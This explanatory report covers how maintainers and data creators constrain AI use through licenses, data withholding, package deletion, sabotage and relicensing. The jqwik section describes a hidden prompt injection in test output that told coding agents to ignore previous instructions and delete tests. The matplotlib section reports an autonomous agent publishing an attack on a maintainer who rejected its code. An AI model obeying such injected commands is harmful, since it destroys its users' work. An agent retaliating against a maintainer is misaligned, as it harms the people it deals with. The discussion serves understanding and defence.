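# How open-source maintainers and data creators can constrain the use of AI

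## What do AI systems take from outsiders, and when does that give outsiders power?

Organizations that use AI systems or offer them to others (deployers) write only part of what they run. Programmers elsewhere publish the open-source code, researchers release datasets and trained models, and far more people wrote the forum posts, encyclopedia articles and captions that the models learned from. Whoever makes a component is upstream of the people who build on it or use it, and those people are downstream. Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models and datasets, hosted more than two million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

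Maintainers and data creators who object to how their work is used sometimes delete a package, change its license, forbid particular uses, withdraw a dataset or refuse to let anyone train on their work. They usually have no say inside the company that uses the component. Any power they have comes from the law that protects the component and from how much trouble the company would have without it.

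### From dataset to model to application

The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for sentences that have similar meanings. A search tool can then compare a question with thousands of documents by comparing their numbers. Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, took a snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models on July 9, 2026 and found this one in first place, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total. Downloads are a poor guide to how many products rely on the model, because a server that fetches the file every night adds one download each time.

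The developers made the model during an event organized by Hugging Face, by further training an existing small language model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Given one half of a pair, the model had to pick the other half out of a random selection. A copy of the model card, the description that accompanies a model, on Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page lists 1.17 billion available pairs, 726 million of them from Reddit comments. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or about 102 million draws, so more than nine in ten of the available pairs were never used in this round of training. If a Reddit user had deleted a single comment beforehand, it would almost certainly have made no difference to the model.

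Training produced a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The file on Hugging Face is 90.9 megabytes, small enough to fit on any laptop. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 1,656 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that use the model. Such counts can't include private code inside companies.

Jewitt and colleagues examined one model labeled Apache-2.0, a license that allows nearly any use. Of the 21 datasets that the model's publishers declare as training data, nine carry no license. Three more carry share-alike terms, which require anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the same terms. A developer who reads only the model's label will probably conclude that the rights are in order. The researchers call the loss or replacement of terms along the AI supply chain "license laundering". Because they read labels,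 they counted a dataset marked "other" as unlicensed even if its creator wrote proper terms somewhere else. Share-alike terms also bind the model only if a trained model is legally a derivative of its data, which lawyers dispute.

A bigger gap is that the list of 21 datasets on Hugging Face omits the Reddit comments that make up 62% of the pairs, although it includes Stack Exchange, WikiAnswers, Simple Wikipedia and captions from Flickr. Someone who checked the license of every declared dataset would miss the largest group of contributors.

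Running the model also takes software. Applications commonly load it through Sentence Transformers, a code library that Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych created at the Technical University of Darmstadt in 2019. More than a million people now use the library each month. An application that loads the model this way has the library as a dependency, meaning software it needs to be built or run. Since late 2023, Tom Aarsen of Hugging Face has been the library's maintainer, the person who controls an open-source project's releases. The university formally handed the project to Hugging Face in October 2025, according to TU Darmstadt's *UKP Lab transfers maintenance and further development of Sentence Transformers* (2025).

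Developers usually get a library from a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, rather than directly from its maintainer. Their build tools often download it automatically, so a maintainer's change can spread to many programs before anyone has looked at it. A user who dislikes the change can start a fork, a separately maintained copy of the project, if the original code's license allows it.

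### The main families of license

Someone who writes code or text ordinarily holds the copyright in it from the start. Copyright reserves certain acts to its holder, including copying, adapting and distributing the work. Anyone else generally needs permission to do these things, and the holder may attach conditions. A creator who posts a dataset on a public website without a license therefore keeps all rights to it, and others are not free to take it. Jewitt and colleagues sort the license labels they found into seven groups, which provide a useful overview.

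| Family | Examples | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, BSD-3-Clause, Apache-2.0 | Nearly anything, if they keep the license text and notices |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Nearly anything, but derivatives they distribute must carry the same terms |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA, LGPL, MPL | Adapt and share, with the same terms on the adapted part |
| Restrictive Creative Commons | CC BY-NC, CC BY-ND | Share the work, but without commercial use or without altering it |
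| Machine-learning licenses | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Use and adapt the work, within limits that include a list of forbidden uses |
| Public domain | CC0, Unlicense | Anything |
| Unknown | No label, or "other" | With no license at all, only what the law allows without permission |

Even permissive licenses have conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who drops the license text or the copyright notice may lose the license's permissions and be subject to ordinary copyright again. An older listing of MiniLM's files on Hugging Face shows the weights, a readme and some configuration files, but no separate license file, so even a conscientious user has little to pass on besides the license label.

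The GPL, a copyleft license, requires companies to share source code only when they distribute the software, so a company can run an AI service with modified GPL code on its own servers without sharing that code. The AGPL extends the duty to share source code to software that people use over a network.

A use restriction is a license clause that forbids named uses, such as surveillance. A responsible AI license, or RAIL, is a license for models, code or data that contains such clauses and requires users to pass them on. Licenses with use restrictions, including RAILs, do not count as open source by the usual definitions. Singhal (2024), of the Free Software Foundation Europe, notes that the first of the free-software movement's four freedoms is to run a program for any purpose, and that the Open Source Definition prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavor. Stack Overflow's *Can you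 stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) recounts the Free Software Foundation's practical argument against such restrictions. If one author bans military use and another bans meat production, a program with hundreds of dependencies soon has more conditions than anybody can follow, and users turn to proprietary software.

### Permission and agreement

A copyright license is permission to use a work on certain terms. Copyright binds everyone, so even a stranger who found the work on another site and never agreed to anything infringes by copying it outside those terms. A contract is an agreement that binds only the people who accepted it, but it can cover acts that copyright does not restrict, such as what a person does with a model's answers.

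Many documents called licenses try to be both a permission and a contract. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which made the case for use restrictions in AI, treats a license as a contract that grants permission. It lists breach of contract and infringement as claims a creator could bring against a violator. For models, the infringement claim may not be available, because weights are numbers produced by a training procedure. If no copyright exists in them, the developer has no permission to grant or refuse. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) warns that developers may have no legal power over what users do with released weights.

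### Power over training and power over use

Some methods affect how a model is built, while others affect how people use it afterwards, and success at one stage doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. For example, a photographer who keeps a picture out of a training set has no influence over what the finished model does. Similarly, a developer can ban surveillance in a model's license, but that doesn't affect what data the next company trains on.

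Creators can try to keep their work out of future training by no longer posting, deleting old material, or publishing an opt-out, which is a signal or request that a work not be used to train AI. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the term data strike for withholding or deleting data as a form of pressure. Withdrawing a dataset also affects training, since it cuts off new downloads from the official source. None of these methods removes anything from existing weights, which takes retraining or an order to delete the model. *Data Leverage* gives one American precedent for such an order, from 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models trained on them.

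Code maintainers can affect both training and deployment, since both run on software. They can delete a package from the registry or alter it. Software that a maintainer alters in protest is called protestware. Maintainers can also relicense their code, releasing future versions under different terms. Existing versions normally keep the old terms, so users who are content with an older version can keep using it.

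Withdrawing a model restricts its use only by people who don't already have a copy. For example, one user's mirror of MiniLM on Hugging Face contains the weights, about 92 megabytes, and keeps the Apache-2.0 terms. If the publishers took down the original, anyone could still use the mirror, and the model's own license would permit it.

None of these distinguishes between uses. Deletion, for example, affects a hospital and an arms maker alike. Only a use restriction can single out the use that the creator objects to, but its author has to foresee that use. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) describes this as close to impossible for AI, because people find new uses after release and opinions change about which uses are acceptable.

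A creator's control over how their work is used depends heavily on whether they release files or run a service. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven members of an open-source project that makes deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body. The project's leaders publicly opposed pornographic use without consent and had discussed a content filter, but many participants saw no point in one because anyone can remove it from open code. One participant noted that apps that process pictures on a company's own server can and do filter nudity. The study distinguishes harms from how a system is implemented, which open code exposes to scrutiny, from harms from how people use it, which open code does little to prevent.

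### Four conditions for leverage

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power comes from dependence. Party A has power over party B to the extent that B wants something A controls and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Vincent and colleagues apply this idea to data, defining data leverage as power derived from technologies' dependence on human-generated data. Outsiders therefore have power over an AI deployer when the deployer needs the component they supply and cannot easily replace it. Creators who rely on rules also need breaches to be detectable and penalties to be credible.

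A component's popularity can overstate how much AI developers need it. Hugging Face reports that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads on its platform, but this doesn't show that their creators hold a great deal of power, since a component can be widely used because it is free and convenient. Individual data creators have even less power, because extra data tends to bring diminishing returns and one person's share of a billion pairs is close to nothing. To gain power, they would have to act in large groups or hold rare data.

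The difficulty of switching to a substitute varies more. MiniLM has many rivals, with more than 16,000 Sentence Transformers models available on Hugging Face. A company that switched would have to run every stored document through the new model, because the number lists from two different models are not comparable, but this mostly takes computer time. Members of the deepfake project also told Widder and colleagues that users would move to another tool if theirs disappeared. They had an interest in believing this because it made their own part in any harm look smaller, but they could name the competitors.

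How easily an owner can detect unlicensed use depends on the kind of component. Contractor and colleagues note that an owner may find a photo online, whereas unlicensed use of a spelling corrector is much harder to detect. MiniLM is also hard to detect, because it runs on a server where it helps rank search results, and outsiders who see the results have no obvious way to tell which model ranked them.

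To penalize violators, a creator needs money and a court that will hear the case. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), a paper on technical barriers to misuse, notes that violators may live in countries that do not enforce license terms or may be hard to identify, and that creators may lack the resources to monitor anyone. Money is scarce even for successful projects. Open models account for 20% of usage but 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). However, Contractor and colleagues argue that large organizations largely police themselves, because their lawyers review the terms of any software before staff may use it. This seems plausible for a bank and much less so for an anonymous developer, and they give no measurements to support it.

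Deleting work and withholding data do not depend on the last two conditions in the same way. A maintainer who removes a package doesn't need to find out who was misusing it. If users have no copies or alternatives, the removal works on all of them at once.

### What a deployer would do

An example with invented figures shows how the conditions interact. Suppose a deployer uses a component whose license forbids one of the deployer's products. Complying would cost $300,000 in lost business, and replacing the component would cost $80,000. Ignoring the license would be cheapest, because a 2% chance of a $1 million loss has an expected cost of $20,000.

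| Case | Comply | Replace | Breach (expected) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of loss | $300,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | Breach |
| 50% chance of loss | $300,000 | $80,000 | $500,000 | Replace |
| 50% chance, costlier replacement | $300,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | Comply |

Now suppose that creators get much better at catching and suing violators, and the chance of a loss rises to 50%. Breach now has an expected cost of $500,000, so the deployer replaces the component for $80,000. The deployer would do the same at any chance above 8%, where the expected loss passes $80,000, so more enforcement beyond that point doesn't change the decision. The deployer would comply only if breach and replacement each cost more than $300,000. In general, the deployer complies only when C is smaller than both R and p × L, where C is the cost of complying, R is the cost of replacing the component,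 p is the chance of a loss and L is the size of that loss.

The 2% could be a 10% chance that anyone notices the breach multiplied by a 20% chance that the person who notices then sues and wins. Perfect detection alone would raise the 2% to 20%, which is enough to end the breach but not to bring about compliance.

Real companies are more averse to risk than this. Many would pay well over $20,000 to avoid a 2% chance of losing $1 million, especially if the loss includes bad publicity, and a legal department may rule out breach whatever the odds. The deployer must then choose between complying and replacing, and the cheap substitute is still the better option. If the product earns less than $80,000, however, the deployer would do better to drop it.

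Whether replacement counts as a success depends on what the creator wanted. Switching to another component costs the deployer $80,000 but lets the surveillance continue, so it satisfies a maintainer who wants no part in surveillance but not one who wants to stop it.

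## What happens when a maintainer deletes or sabotages a package?

Maintainers have deleted packages in protest and released sabotaged versions, mostly in disputes unrelated to AI. Those cases are still relevant because AI companies get much of their software from the same registries as everyone else and can respond in the same ways.

### left-pad

In March 2016, the messaging company Kik asked the programmer Azer Koçulu to give up the name of his package kik on the npm registry. The name was Kik's trademark, and the company mentioned lawyers. Koçulu refused, but npm, Inc., which ran the registry, decided to give Kik the name. On March 22, Koçulu deleted all 273 of his packages in protest against corporate interests in open source. One of them was left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package that lengthened a piece of text by adding characters at the front.

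Thousands of projects depended on left-pad, including Babel, a tool that converts new JavaScript into a form that older browsers understand. Meta, PayPal, Netflix, Spotify and Kik itself also depended on it. Their developers could no longer build or install the affected software because the build tool tried to download a file that was no longer in the registry. Programs that were already running did not need the file again, so they kept working. Similarly, deleting a package today could delay an AI service's next release, but it would not stop the chatbot already running on the server.

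npm restored left-pad from a backup after about two hours. Another developer had already republished the code under the same name, but as version 1.0.0, which didn't help projects that required version 0.0.3. Laurie Voss, npm's chief technology officer, wrote that the company "picked the needs of the many", although staff disagreed about whether this was right.

Koçulu got a great deal of attention but did not get the name. The most lasting result was a new npm rule against the method he had used. Maintainers could no longer delete a package once it was more than 24 hours old and at least one other project depended on it.

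### chef-sugar

The best candidate for a successful deletion is Seth Vargo's removal of Chef Sugar. Vargo had worked for Chef, a Seattle company whose software configures and manages servers, and had written Chef Sugar as an open-source add-on. In September 2019 an activist pointed out on Twitter that Chef had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an American agency widely condemned for separating migrant children from their parents. Vargo told Motherboard that he was having trouble sleeping and "could not be complicit". He publicly asked Chef to respond and, after 72 hours without a reply, removed the code from his GitHub account and from RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language.

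Chef replaced the missing packages in about three hours, according to its own account (Chef, 2019). The first report of failures came at about 7:30 a.m. on September 19. By 8:46 staff had traced them to the missing packages, and at 10:47 they republished the code under new names. The code's Apache license would have let anyone do this. Chef also asked RubyGems to restore the originals. RubyGems wanted proof of ownership, so Chef sent Vargo's employment dates and an agreement he had signed about inventions and confidential information. That evening RubyGems accepted that the packages belonged to Chef.

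The original packages were back the next morning, by 9:09 according to Chef's outage log, or starting at 11:28 according to the company's timeline. The disruption therefore lasted at most 26 to 28 hours. It affected only some customers, because anyone who already had the packages could keep using them.

Vargo's position was weaker than Koçulu's in one respect, because he had written the packages as an employee and employers commonly own such code. He controlled the releases but had no right to withdraw them, which is probably true of many people who maintain open-source software as part of their job.

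### Why Chef gave up the contract

On the day of the deletion, Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, told employees that working with ICE was "a principled decision" and had nothing to do with the contract's value. He thought it inappropriate for the company to choose among government agencies based on their policies. Four days later, Chef announced that it would not renew its contracts with ICE and Customs and Border Protection when they expired over the following year. It also promised to donate an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from the two contracts to charities for the affected families.

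Chef's concession was real but delayed. The company promised to fulfill its existing contracts in full, so ICE lost nothing that week. Reports from that time can't show whether Chef later kept its word.

Journalists disagreed about why Chef decided not to renew its ICE contracts. TNW (2019) thought that the attention drawn by the deletion was "almost certainly" responsible. SiliconANGLE's *DevOps company Chef says it won’t renew ICE contracts after employee backlash* (2019) attributed the decision to employees in its headline, and GeekWire also pointed to employee activism. Crist thanked the many employees who had argued for a change over the past year, and did not mention Vargo.

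Chef had its packages back on Friday and reversed course on Monday, when it no longer needed anything from Vargo, so the outage itself can't have forced the decision. Staff pressure can't be the whole explanation either, because by Crist's own account employees had been pressing for a year without success. The original tweet hadn't been enough either. A *Wired* article quoted by Cogito, in *A Developer Deletes His Code to Protest Its Use by ICE*, described the reaction on Twitter as a minor stir and said that Chef had made no public statement by Thursday morning.

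Most likely, the deletion and the employees' pressure both mattered. The deletion turned a small row into a news story, which gave employees the leverage they had lacked. Crist also had a reason to credit them rather than Vargo, since crediting someone who had just broken customers' systems might encourage others to try it. But this is an inference from the order of events, and the employees might have won that week without the deletion.

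If this account is right, Vargo's success came from publicity and depended on allies inside the company. It would be harder to repeat against a company whose staff didn't care, or after several similar protests had made the story less newsworthy. According to the same *Wired* article, it was unclear whether ICE used Chef Sugar, so Vargo may have disrupted other customers without affecting ICE.

Chef's chief technology officer, Corey Scobie, argued that withholding good software from an agency does not change the policies it has to carry out. GeekWire added the example of CBP's software, which had no way to record that separated relatives belonged together, making it harder to reunite them. Chef's product manages servers and would not have supplied that feature, which weakens the example. In any case, Vargo's stated aim was to avoid complicity, which he could do even if the agency bought an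 equivalent product elsewhere. By that standard the result was mixed, because RubyGems restored his code and Chef kept serving ICE until the contracts ran out.

### colors, faker and node-ipc

By 2022 a maintainer on npm could no longer delete an important package, but could still publish a new version of it. Marak Squires maintained colors, which adds color to text in a terminal, and faker, which generates invented names and addresses for testing. In late 2020 he announced that he would no longer support large companies for free, and suggested that they offer him a six-figure contract or fork the code. In January 2022 he released sabotaged versions of both packages. The new version of colors went into an infinite loop and filled the screen with gibberish, including for users of an Amazon development kit.

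Developers who knew the cause could fix the problem in minutes by returning to an earlier version. Within days npm had removed the bad releases, and other developers continued faker as a fork. No company publicly accepted Squires's offer of a contract. He had shown that large firms relied on his unpaid work, but they could manage without any more of it.

Two months later, Brandon Nozaki Miller sabotaged node-ipc, a package he maintained that lets programs exchange messages, to protest Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On March 7 and 8 he released two updates with code that overwrote a computer's files with heart emojis if the computer appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. He withdrew the destructive code within about a day. A week later he added a component that left a text file with an anti-war message on the user's desktop.

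The updates spread to users who had never heard of node-ipc. Vue.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, depended on the package without specifying an exact version, so some of its users received the altered code automatically. Unity Hub, a program for game developers, was also affected, and its makers issued a fix the same day. Security researchers listed the destructive releases in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Miller gained publicity, much of it hostile, but had no prospect of influencing the war by damaging the files of whoever installed an update.

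Unlike a deletion, an altered package can try to select its targets, but Miller's selection was very crude. An internet address indicates a person's rough location but not their politics, so the code would have treated an opponent of the war in Minsk the same as a government ministry. Several other maintainers protested that spring by making their packages display anti-war messages, which reached the same kind of audience without destroying anything.

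### How users protect themselves against the next protest

If a developer asks for version 1.4 of a package "or anything newer that should be compatible", the build tool fetches the latest suitable release each time, so sabotaged code can arrive overnight. The developer can instead pin the dependency by naming one exact version. A lockfile does this for the whole program by recording the exact version of every dependency, including the dependencies of dependencies, and usually a digital fingerprint of each file. An organization can also build from a private mirror, its own store of the packages it uses.

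| Defense | If the maintainer deletes the package | If the maintainer releases a sabotaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Registry limits on deletion | Prevents most deletions that would matter | No protection |
| Restoration by the registry | Ends the disruption within hours or days | The registry can remove the bad release |
| Pinned version | No protection if the file is gone | Keeps the old version until someone updates |
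| Lockfile | No protection if the file is gone | The same, for indirect dependencies too |
| Private mirror | Builds continue from the stored copy | Keeps the old version, if the mirror doesn't fetch new ones automatically |

Limits on deletion especially hurt would-be protesters because they apply to the packages that give maintainers power. Under npm's 2016 rule, maintainers could still delete a package that nobody used, but not one with thousands of dependents.

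Restoration works because a permissive license lets the registry, or anyone else, keep distributing the code after the maintainer takes it down. Deployers who expect a popular package to return within hours have little reason to negotiate with the maintainer, since the removal only delays them briefly.

Pins and lockfiles slow the spread of a sabotaged release, which gives others time to discover it. If a release is caught on its second day, a company that updates once a month will probably never install it. The protest mainly reaches those who update quickly or automatically. Updating slowly helps protect users from sabotage, but it also delays security fixes.

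Private mirrors protect against both deletion and sabotage, but they require storage and staff time. A large AI company can easily maintain one, while a student or a small charity may not bother. Deleting a package to hurt a large deployer may therefore disrupt smaller users more than the deployer. This was less true in 2016, when the deletion of left-pad disrupted some of the richest companies on the internet, but each such incident gives companies another reason to prepare.

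Users who rely on these defenses still lose the maintainer's future work. A company that stays on an old version must eventually find its own fixes for new security flaws and make the code work with newer systems. This gives a maintainer some lasting leverage if the project is large and complicated, but practically none if it is 11 lines long.

### jqwik and the message to AI agents

In May 2026 a maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, tried to stop AI systems from using the package while leaving it available to people. A programmer states a rule that should always hold, for example that sorting a list never changes its length, and jqwik tests it on 1,000 inputs by default. Programmers increasingly leave such work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run the tests, read the results and make corrections.

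On May 25, Johannes Link, the developer who maintains jqwik, released version 1.10.0 on Maven Central, the main registry for Java. Whenever the tests ran, the new version also printed a line telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Link had written on his blog the previous November that generative AI is unethical and that a software project is entitled to oppose it.

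This is a prompt injection, which is text placed where an AI system will read it in the hope that the system will treat it as a command. Coding agents are exposed to it because they read the output of the programs they run and also receive their instructions as text. Link's version also printed control characters that erased the line from an interactive terminal, so a person watching the tests would see nothing unusual. An agent or log file that captured the raw output would still receive the whole message. Link's user guide later presented the concealment as a courtesy to human readers.

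An ordinary security scanner would not have flagged the release, because scanners look for things like suspicious network connections or file tampering, and the addition was one sentence of plain English. Checks on the package's origin didn't help either, since the real maintainer had published it through the normal process. The attacker behind the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor also used a trusted position, but was an infiltrator rather than a protesting maintainer. The new method's name indicated that it contained a message for coding agents, so its purpose was obvious to anyone who looked at the source code, but few people do that for a minor update to a testing tool.

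Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that on May 27 the developer Ramon Batllet noticed an odd line in his project's logs after an automated tool had updated jqwik. He decompiled the package, found the cause and reported it publicly. After complaints, Link added a disclosure to the release notes and a statement that AI agents should not use jqwik. In the public discussion he called the line "openly communicated resistance", although the original notes had not mentioned it.

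The message does not seem to have worked. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, first ran Batllet's tests, it flagged the line, refused to act on it and traced it to the package. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* claims otherwise in its title, but Snyk, a security company with a commercial reason to emphasize the danger, described the real impact as limited. Still, the evidence that agents refuse is one documented encounter with one agent. Snyk warned that a weaker agent might comply, and if that agent had permission to delete files, it could destroy work that its user had not backed up.

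AI developers want their models to resist prompt injection because criminals use it to steal data. Link's method therefore depends on a flaw that the industry is already trying to fix for other reasons. A maintainer might catch careless users of weak agents this way, but well-funded deployers with the strongest models would be the last to be affected.

Link soon released version 1.10.1 and told users to abandon 1.10.0. According to the "Anti-AI Usage Clause" section of jqwik's user guide, the new version includes a line telling AI agents that they must not use the library and should ignore all results from its tests. The line no longer asks them to delete anything. It is also visible to people by default, and they have to change the settings to hide it.

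The milder message would still make the library useless to an agent that obeyed it, since tests have no value if the agent ignores their results. But an agent that disobeyed the harsher command can disobey this one too. The notice in the guide would be enough for a user who respects Link's wishes.

Some users left jqwik. Batllet removed it from his project, and a maintainer of PostgreSQL's Java driver said he would look for another testing library. A reader of Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* posted a fork without the message.

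Whether these departures count against Link depends on what he wanted. Batllet was using a coding agent, so his leaving is close to the request now in the guide. If Link wanted no part in AI-assisted programming, the episode partly succeeded, because everyone who follows jqwik now knows his position. It did not reduce AI-assisted programming, since Batllet could keep using the same agent with a different library, and it did not affect how anyone builds AI models. Earlier versions of jqwik remain available to both people and agents.

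### Markers that detect unreviewed contributions

Other maintainers address AI agents because the agents send them too much bad code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) is by a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project had received so many low-quality contributions from coding agents that reviewers struggled to keep up. It now requires that a human be involved in every contribution of new code and show that they understand the changes. When the volunteer closed a submission from an autonomous agent, the agent published an article attacking his character.

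A rule like this is hard to enforce if maintainers can't tell whether a person has looked at the code. In 2026, two important Linux projects added markers to the instruction files that coding agents read before working on a project. The two were NetworkManager, which handles network connections, and systemd, which starts and supervises other programs. The markers help maintainers recognize AI-written contributions that nobody reviewed before submitting them.

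Like Link's message, these markers rely on an agent reading text that a careless user does not. They control what comes into the project, but not what people do with the software afterwards. A company can run systemd on every server in an AI data center without encountering the marker. An agent that follows the marker puts nobody's files at risk, and if an agent ignores it, the maintainers lose a clue and have to review the code as usual.

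The markers are therefore much less controversial than jqwik, and also much less ambitious. Maintainers have power over contributions because they decide what to accept. They don't need the agent's developer to cooperate, and a contributor they refuse can't get code into the official version by keeping an old copy of the package.

### Do maintainers have the right to do this?

Most people accept that volunteer maintainers have the right to stop working. Maintainers are usually unpaid, open-source licenses generally disclaim any warranty, and companies that profit from free code have no obvious claim to its author's future labor. Vargo went further and described "a moral and ethical obligation" to keep his code from being used for evil. On this view, a maintainer who knows about a serious harm and keeps supplying the tool shares responsibility for that harm, and avoiding it justifies some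 inconvenience to other users.

OSnews saw jqwik as part of a wider conflict. In its view, AI companies were scraping websites on a massive scale and taking creative work without permission, while their opponents had mostly used fairly harmless measures, such as anti-AI policies and tools that block AI crawlers. To someone who accepts this description, Link's message looks like a small escalation by the weaker side.

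Critics object that the harm falls on the wrong people. Chef's other customers had not signed the contract with ICE, the people whose builds failed in 2016 had not taken Koçulu's package name, and neither group had a chance to object beforehand. In March 2022 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, argued that protestware harms open source itself. Users install updates quickly because they trust maintainers. If protests make them hesitate, they will also be slower to install security fixes, including those from maintainers who have never protested.

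The jqwik dispute was also about who was responsible. Some Slashdot readers argued that the blame lies with whoever lets an easily tricked agent delete files, because a sentence can't delete anything itself, and that such an agent would be dangerous anyway. Link made a similar point when he compared the line to a rude remark. Others replied that it was more like a booby trap, because he had written a command hoping a machine would follow it. Batllet complained that the command had no qualifications and no way to opt out.

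The critics have the stronger argument. The agent's owner may well have been careless, but that does not excuse someone who sets out to exploit the carelessness. The concealment is also hard to justify, because a visible notice would have informed the people whose conduct Link wanted to change, while they could discover a hidden one only through its consequences. Still, the first version did no known damage and Link soon replaced it, which makes this case much less serious than node-ipc, whose author distributed working code to destroy strangers' files.

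Deletion is easier to justify than sabotage, because a maintainer who deletes a package stops sharing their work but does nothing to anyone's computer. Vargo could have announced a date for the deletion, which would have given customers with no connection to ICE time to make copies. But Chef would have made copies too, and there would have been no outage for newspapers to report. A warning that spares bystanders usually spares the target as well, which reduces the pressure on it.

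## Does changing a project's license restrain its users?

Relicensing is slower than deletion or sabotage, and it breaks nobody's software. It puts pressure only on users who want the maintainer's future work, and they can avoid the new terms by moving to a fork or, more recently, by having an AI agent write a replacement.

### Who has to agree

In most open-source projects, contributors keep the copyright in the code they write. A maintainer who wants terms that the existing license doesn't allow therefore needs every contributor's permission, which *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) describes as nearly impossible to get for old projects. Some contributors will be unreachable, and if any contributor refuses, the maintainer has to remove or replace that person's code.

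A permissive license largely removes this obstacle, so a project that uses one can adopt stricter terms fairly easily. The MIT license lets anyone who receives the code "sublicense" it, provided they keep the original notice, and developers have long put MIT code into GPL programs and closed products. Moving from the GPL to the MIT license is harder because it requires the copyright holders' consent.

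Companies that run open-source projects often ask outside contributors to sign a contributor license agreement, which typically lets the company release their contributions under other terms. *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk by Richard Fontana, an open-source licensing lawyer, about the resulting asymmetry. Everyone may use the code under the public license, but only the company may also sell it under a proprietary one. Contributors who have signed also lose their veto over later license changes.

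When a project changes its license, earlier releases normally keep their old terms. The Apache license and version 3 of the GPL make their permissions irrevocable for anyone who follows the conditions. The MIT license doesn't mention revocation, but projects that relicense usually leave earlier releases alone, and by then many people already have copies. Anyone who wants to fork the project can start from the last release under the old terms.

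### Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis

Between 2021 and 2024, three companies changed the license terms of widely used software. Elastic did so for the search engine Elasticsearch; HashiCorp for Terraform, which sets up servers and networks from a written description; and Redis for its database of the same name, which keeps data in memory for speed. Many AI applications run on Elasticsearch and Redis because both can store and search the lists of numbers that models like MiniLM produce.

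Elastic and Redis objected to cloud providers, especially Amazon, selling hosted versions of their software. HashiCorp similarly objected to companies building competing products on Terraform.

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | January 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Old license | Apache-2.0 | MPL | BSD |
| New terms | SSPL or Elastic License | BUSL | SSPL or Redis's own license |
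| Fork | OpenSearch | OpenTofu | Valkey |
| Main backers | Amazon | Rival Terraform vendors | Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| First stable release of the fork | After 6 months | After 5 months | After 4 weeks |
| Vendor's return to open source | AGPL option, 2024 | None announced | AGPL option, 2025 |

The Server Side Public License (SSPL) requires anyone who offers the software as a service to publish the source code of the entire service, including the tools for monitoring and backup. Cloud providers would not do that, so the license effectively bans them from offering the software as a service. Fontana summed up the Business Source License (BUSL) as "you can use this, but not in production", with an open-source license replacing it after several years. HashiCorp's version does allow production use, except in products that compete with HashiCorp's own.

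The forks appeared quickly because they started from complete, working code and because experienced people worked on them. Some of Valkey's founders had been core maintainers of Redis.

In *Freeriding and Rebellion*, Dawn Foster and Matt Germonprez (2026) studied all three cases through netnography, which examines a community through its members' online activity. They found that accusations of freeriding became the justification for a sudden, one-sided change in the project's rules. Members then rebelled by forking the code and taking their work elsewhere. The study can't show how often relicensing provokes a fork, because the researchers chose cases in which one had occurred. MongoDB, another database company, moved to the SSPL in 2018, and no fork of similar importance followed. Amazon responded a few months later with its own database, which imitated MongoDB's interface.

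The new terms restrained Amazon, which could no longer offer new versions of Elasticsearch. Amazon also stopped using the name after a separate trademark dispute. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) notes that Elastic and Redis both later returned to open-source terms with the AGPL. Elastic's founder argued at the time that the stricter license had worked, because Amazon was now investing in its own fork. Redis's management made a similar argument but admitted that tightening the license had hurt relations with the community.

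The change affected other users much less. Amazon's customers could buy a similar service under a new name, and most companies that ran the software on their own servers didn't have to change anything. An AI developer could use Redis for any purpose, as long as it didn't sell Redis itself.

The right to fork seems to help large companies most. Fontana said most people can't easily exercise it because a fork costs too much to maintain. Amazon, Google and Oracle could afford to maintain Valkey, and the companies behind OpenTofu had businesses that relied on Terraform. A small company that disliked the new terms of an obscure library would struggle to find such allies.

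Vendors defend relicensing by saying they can't keep paying programmers if a larger company sells the result. Fontana objected that vendors use the new licenses to exploit confusion about what "open" means and to target competitors without admitting it. The vendors' complaint about money is reasonable, but outside contributors had worked for nothing on the understanding that the project would stay open.

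### YOLO and its successors

Unlike these vendors, Joseph Redmon objected to what people did with his software. He was the lead creator of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a system that finds and labels the objects in an image in a single pass through a neural network, fast enough for live video. He put his code in the public domain. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and threat to privacy.

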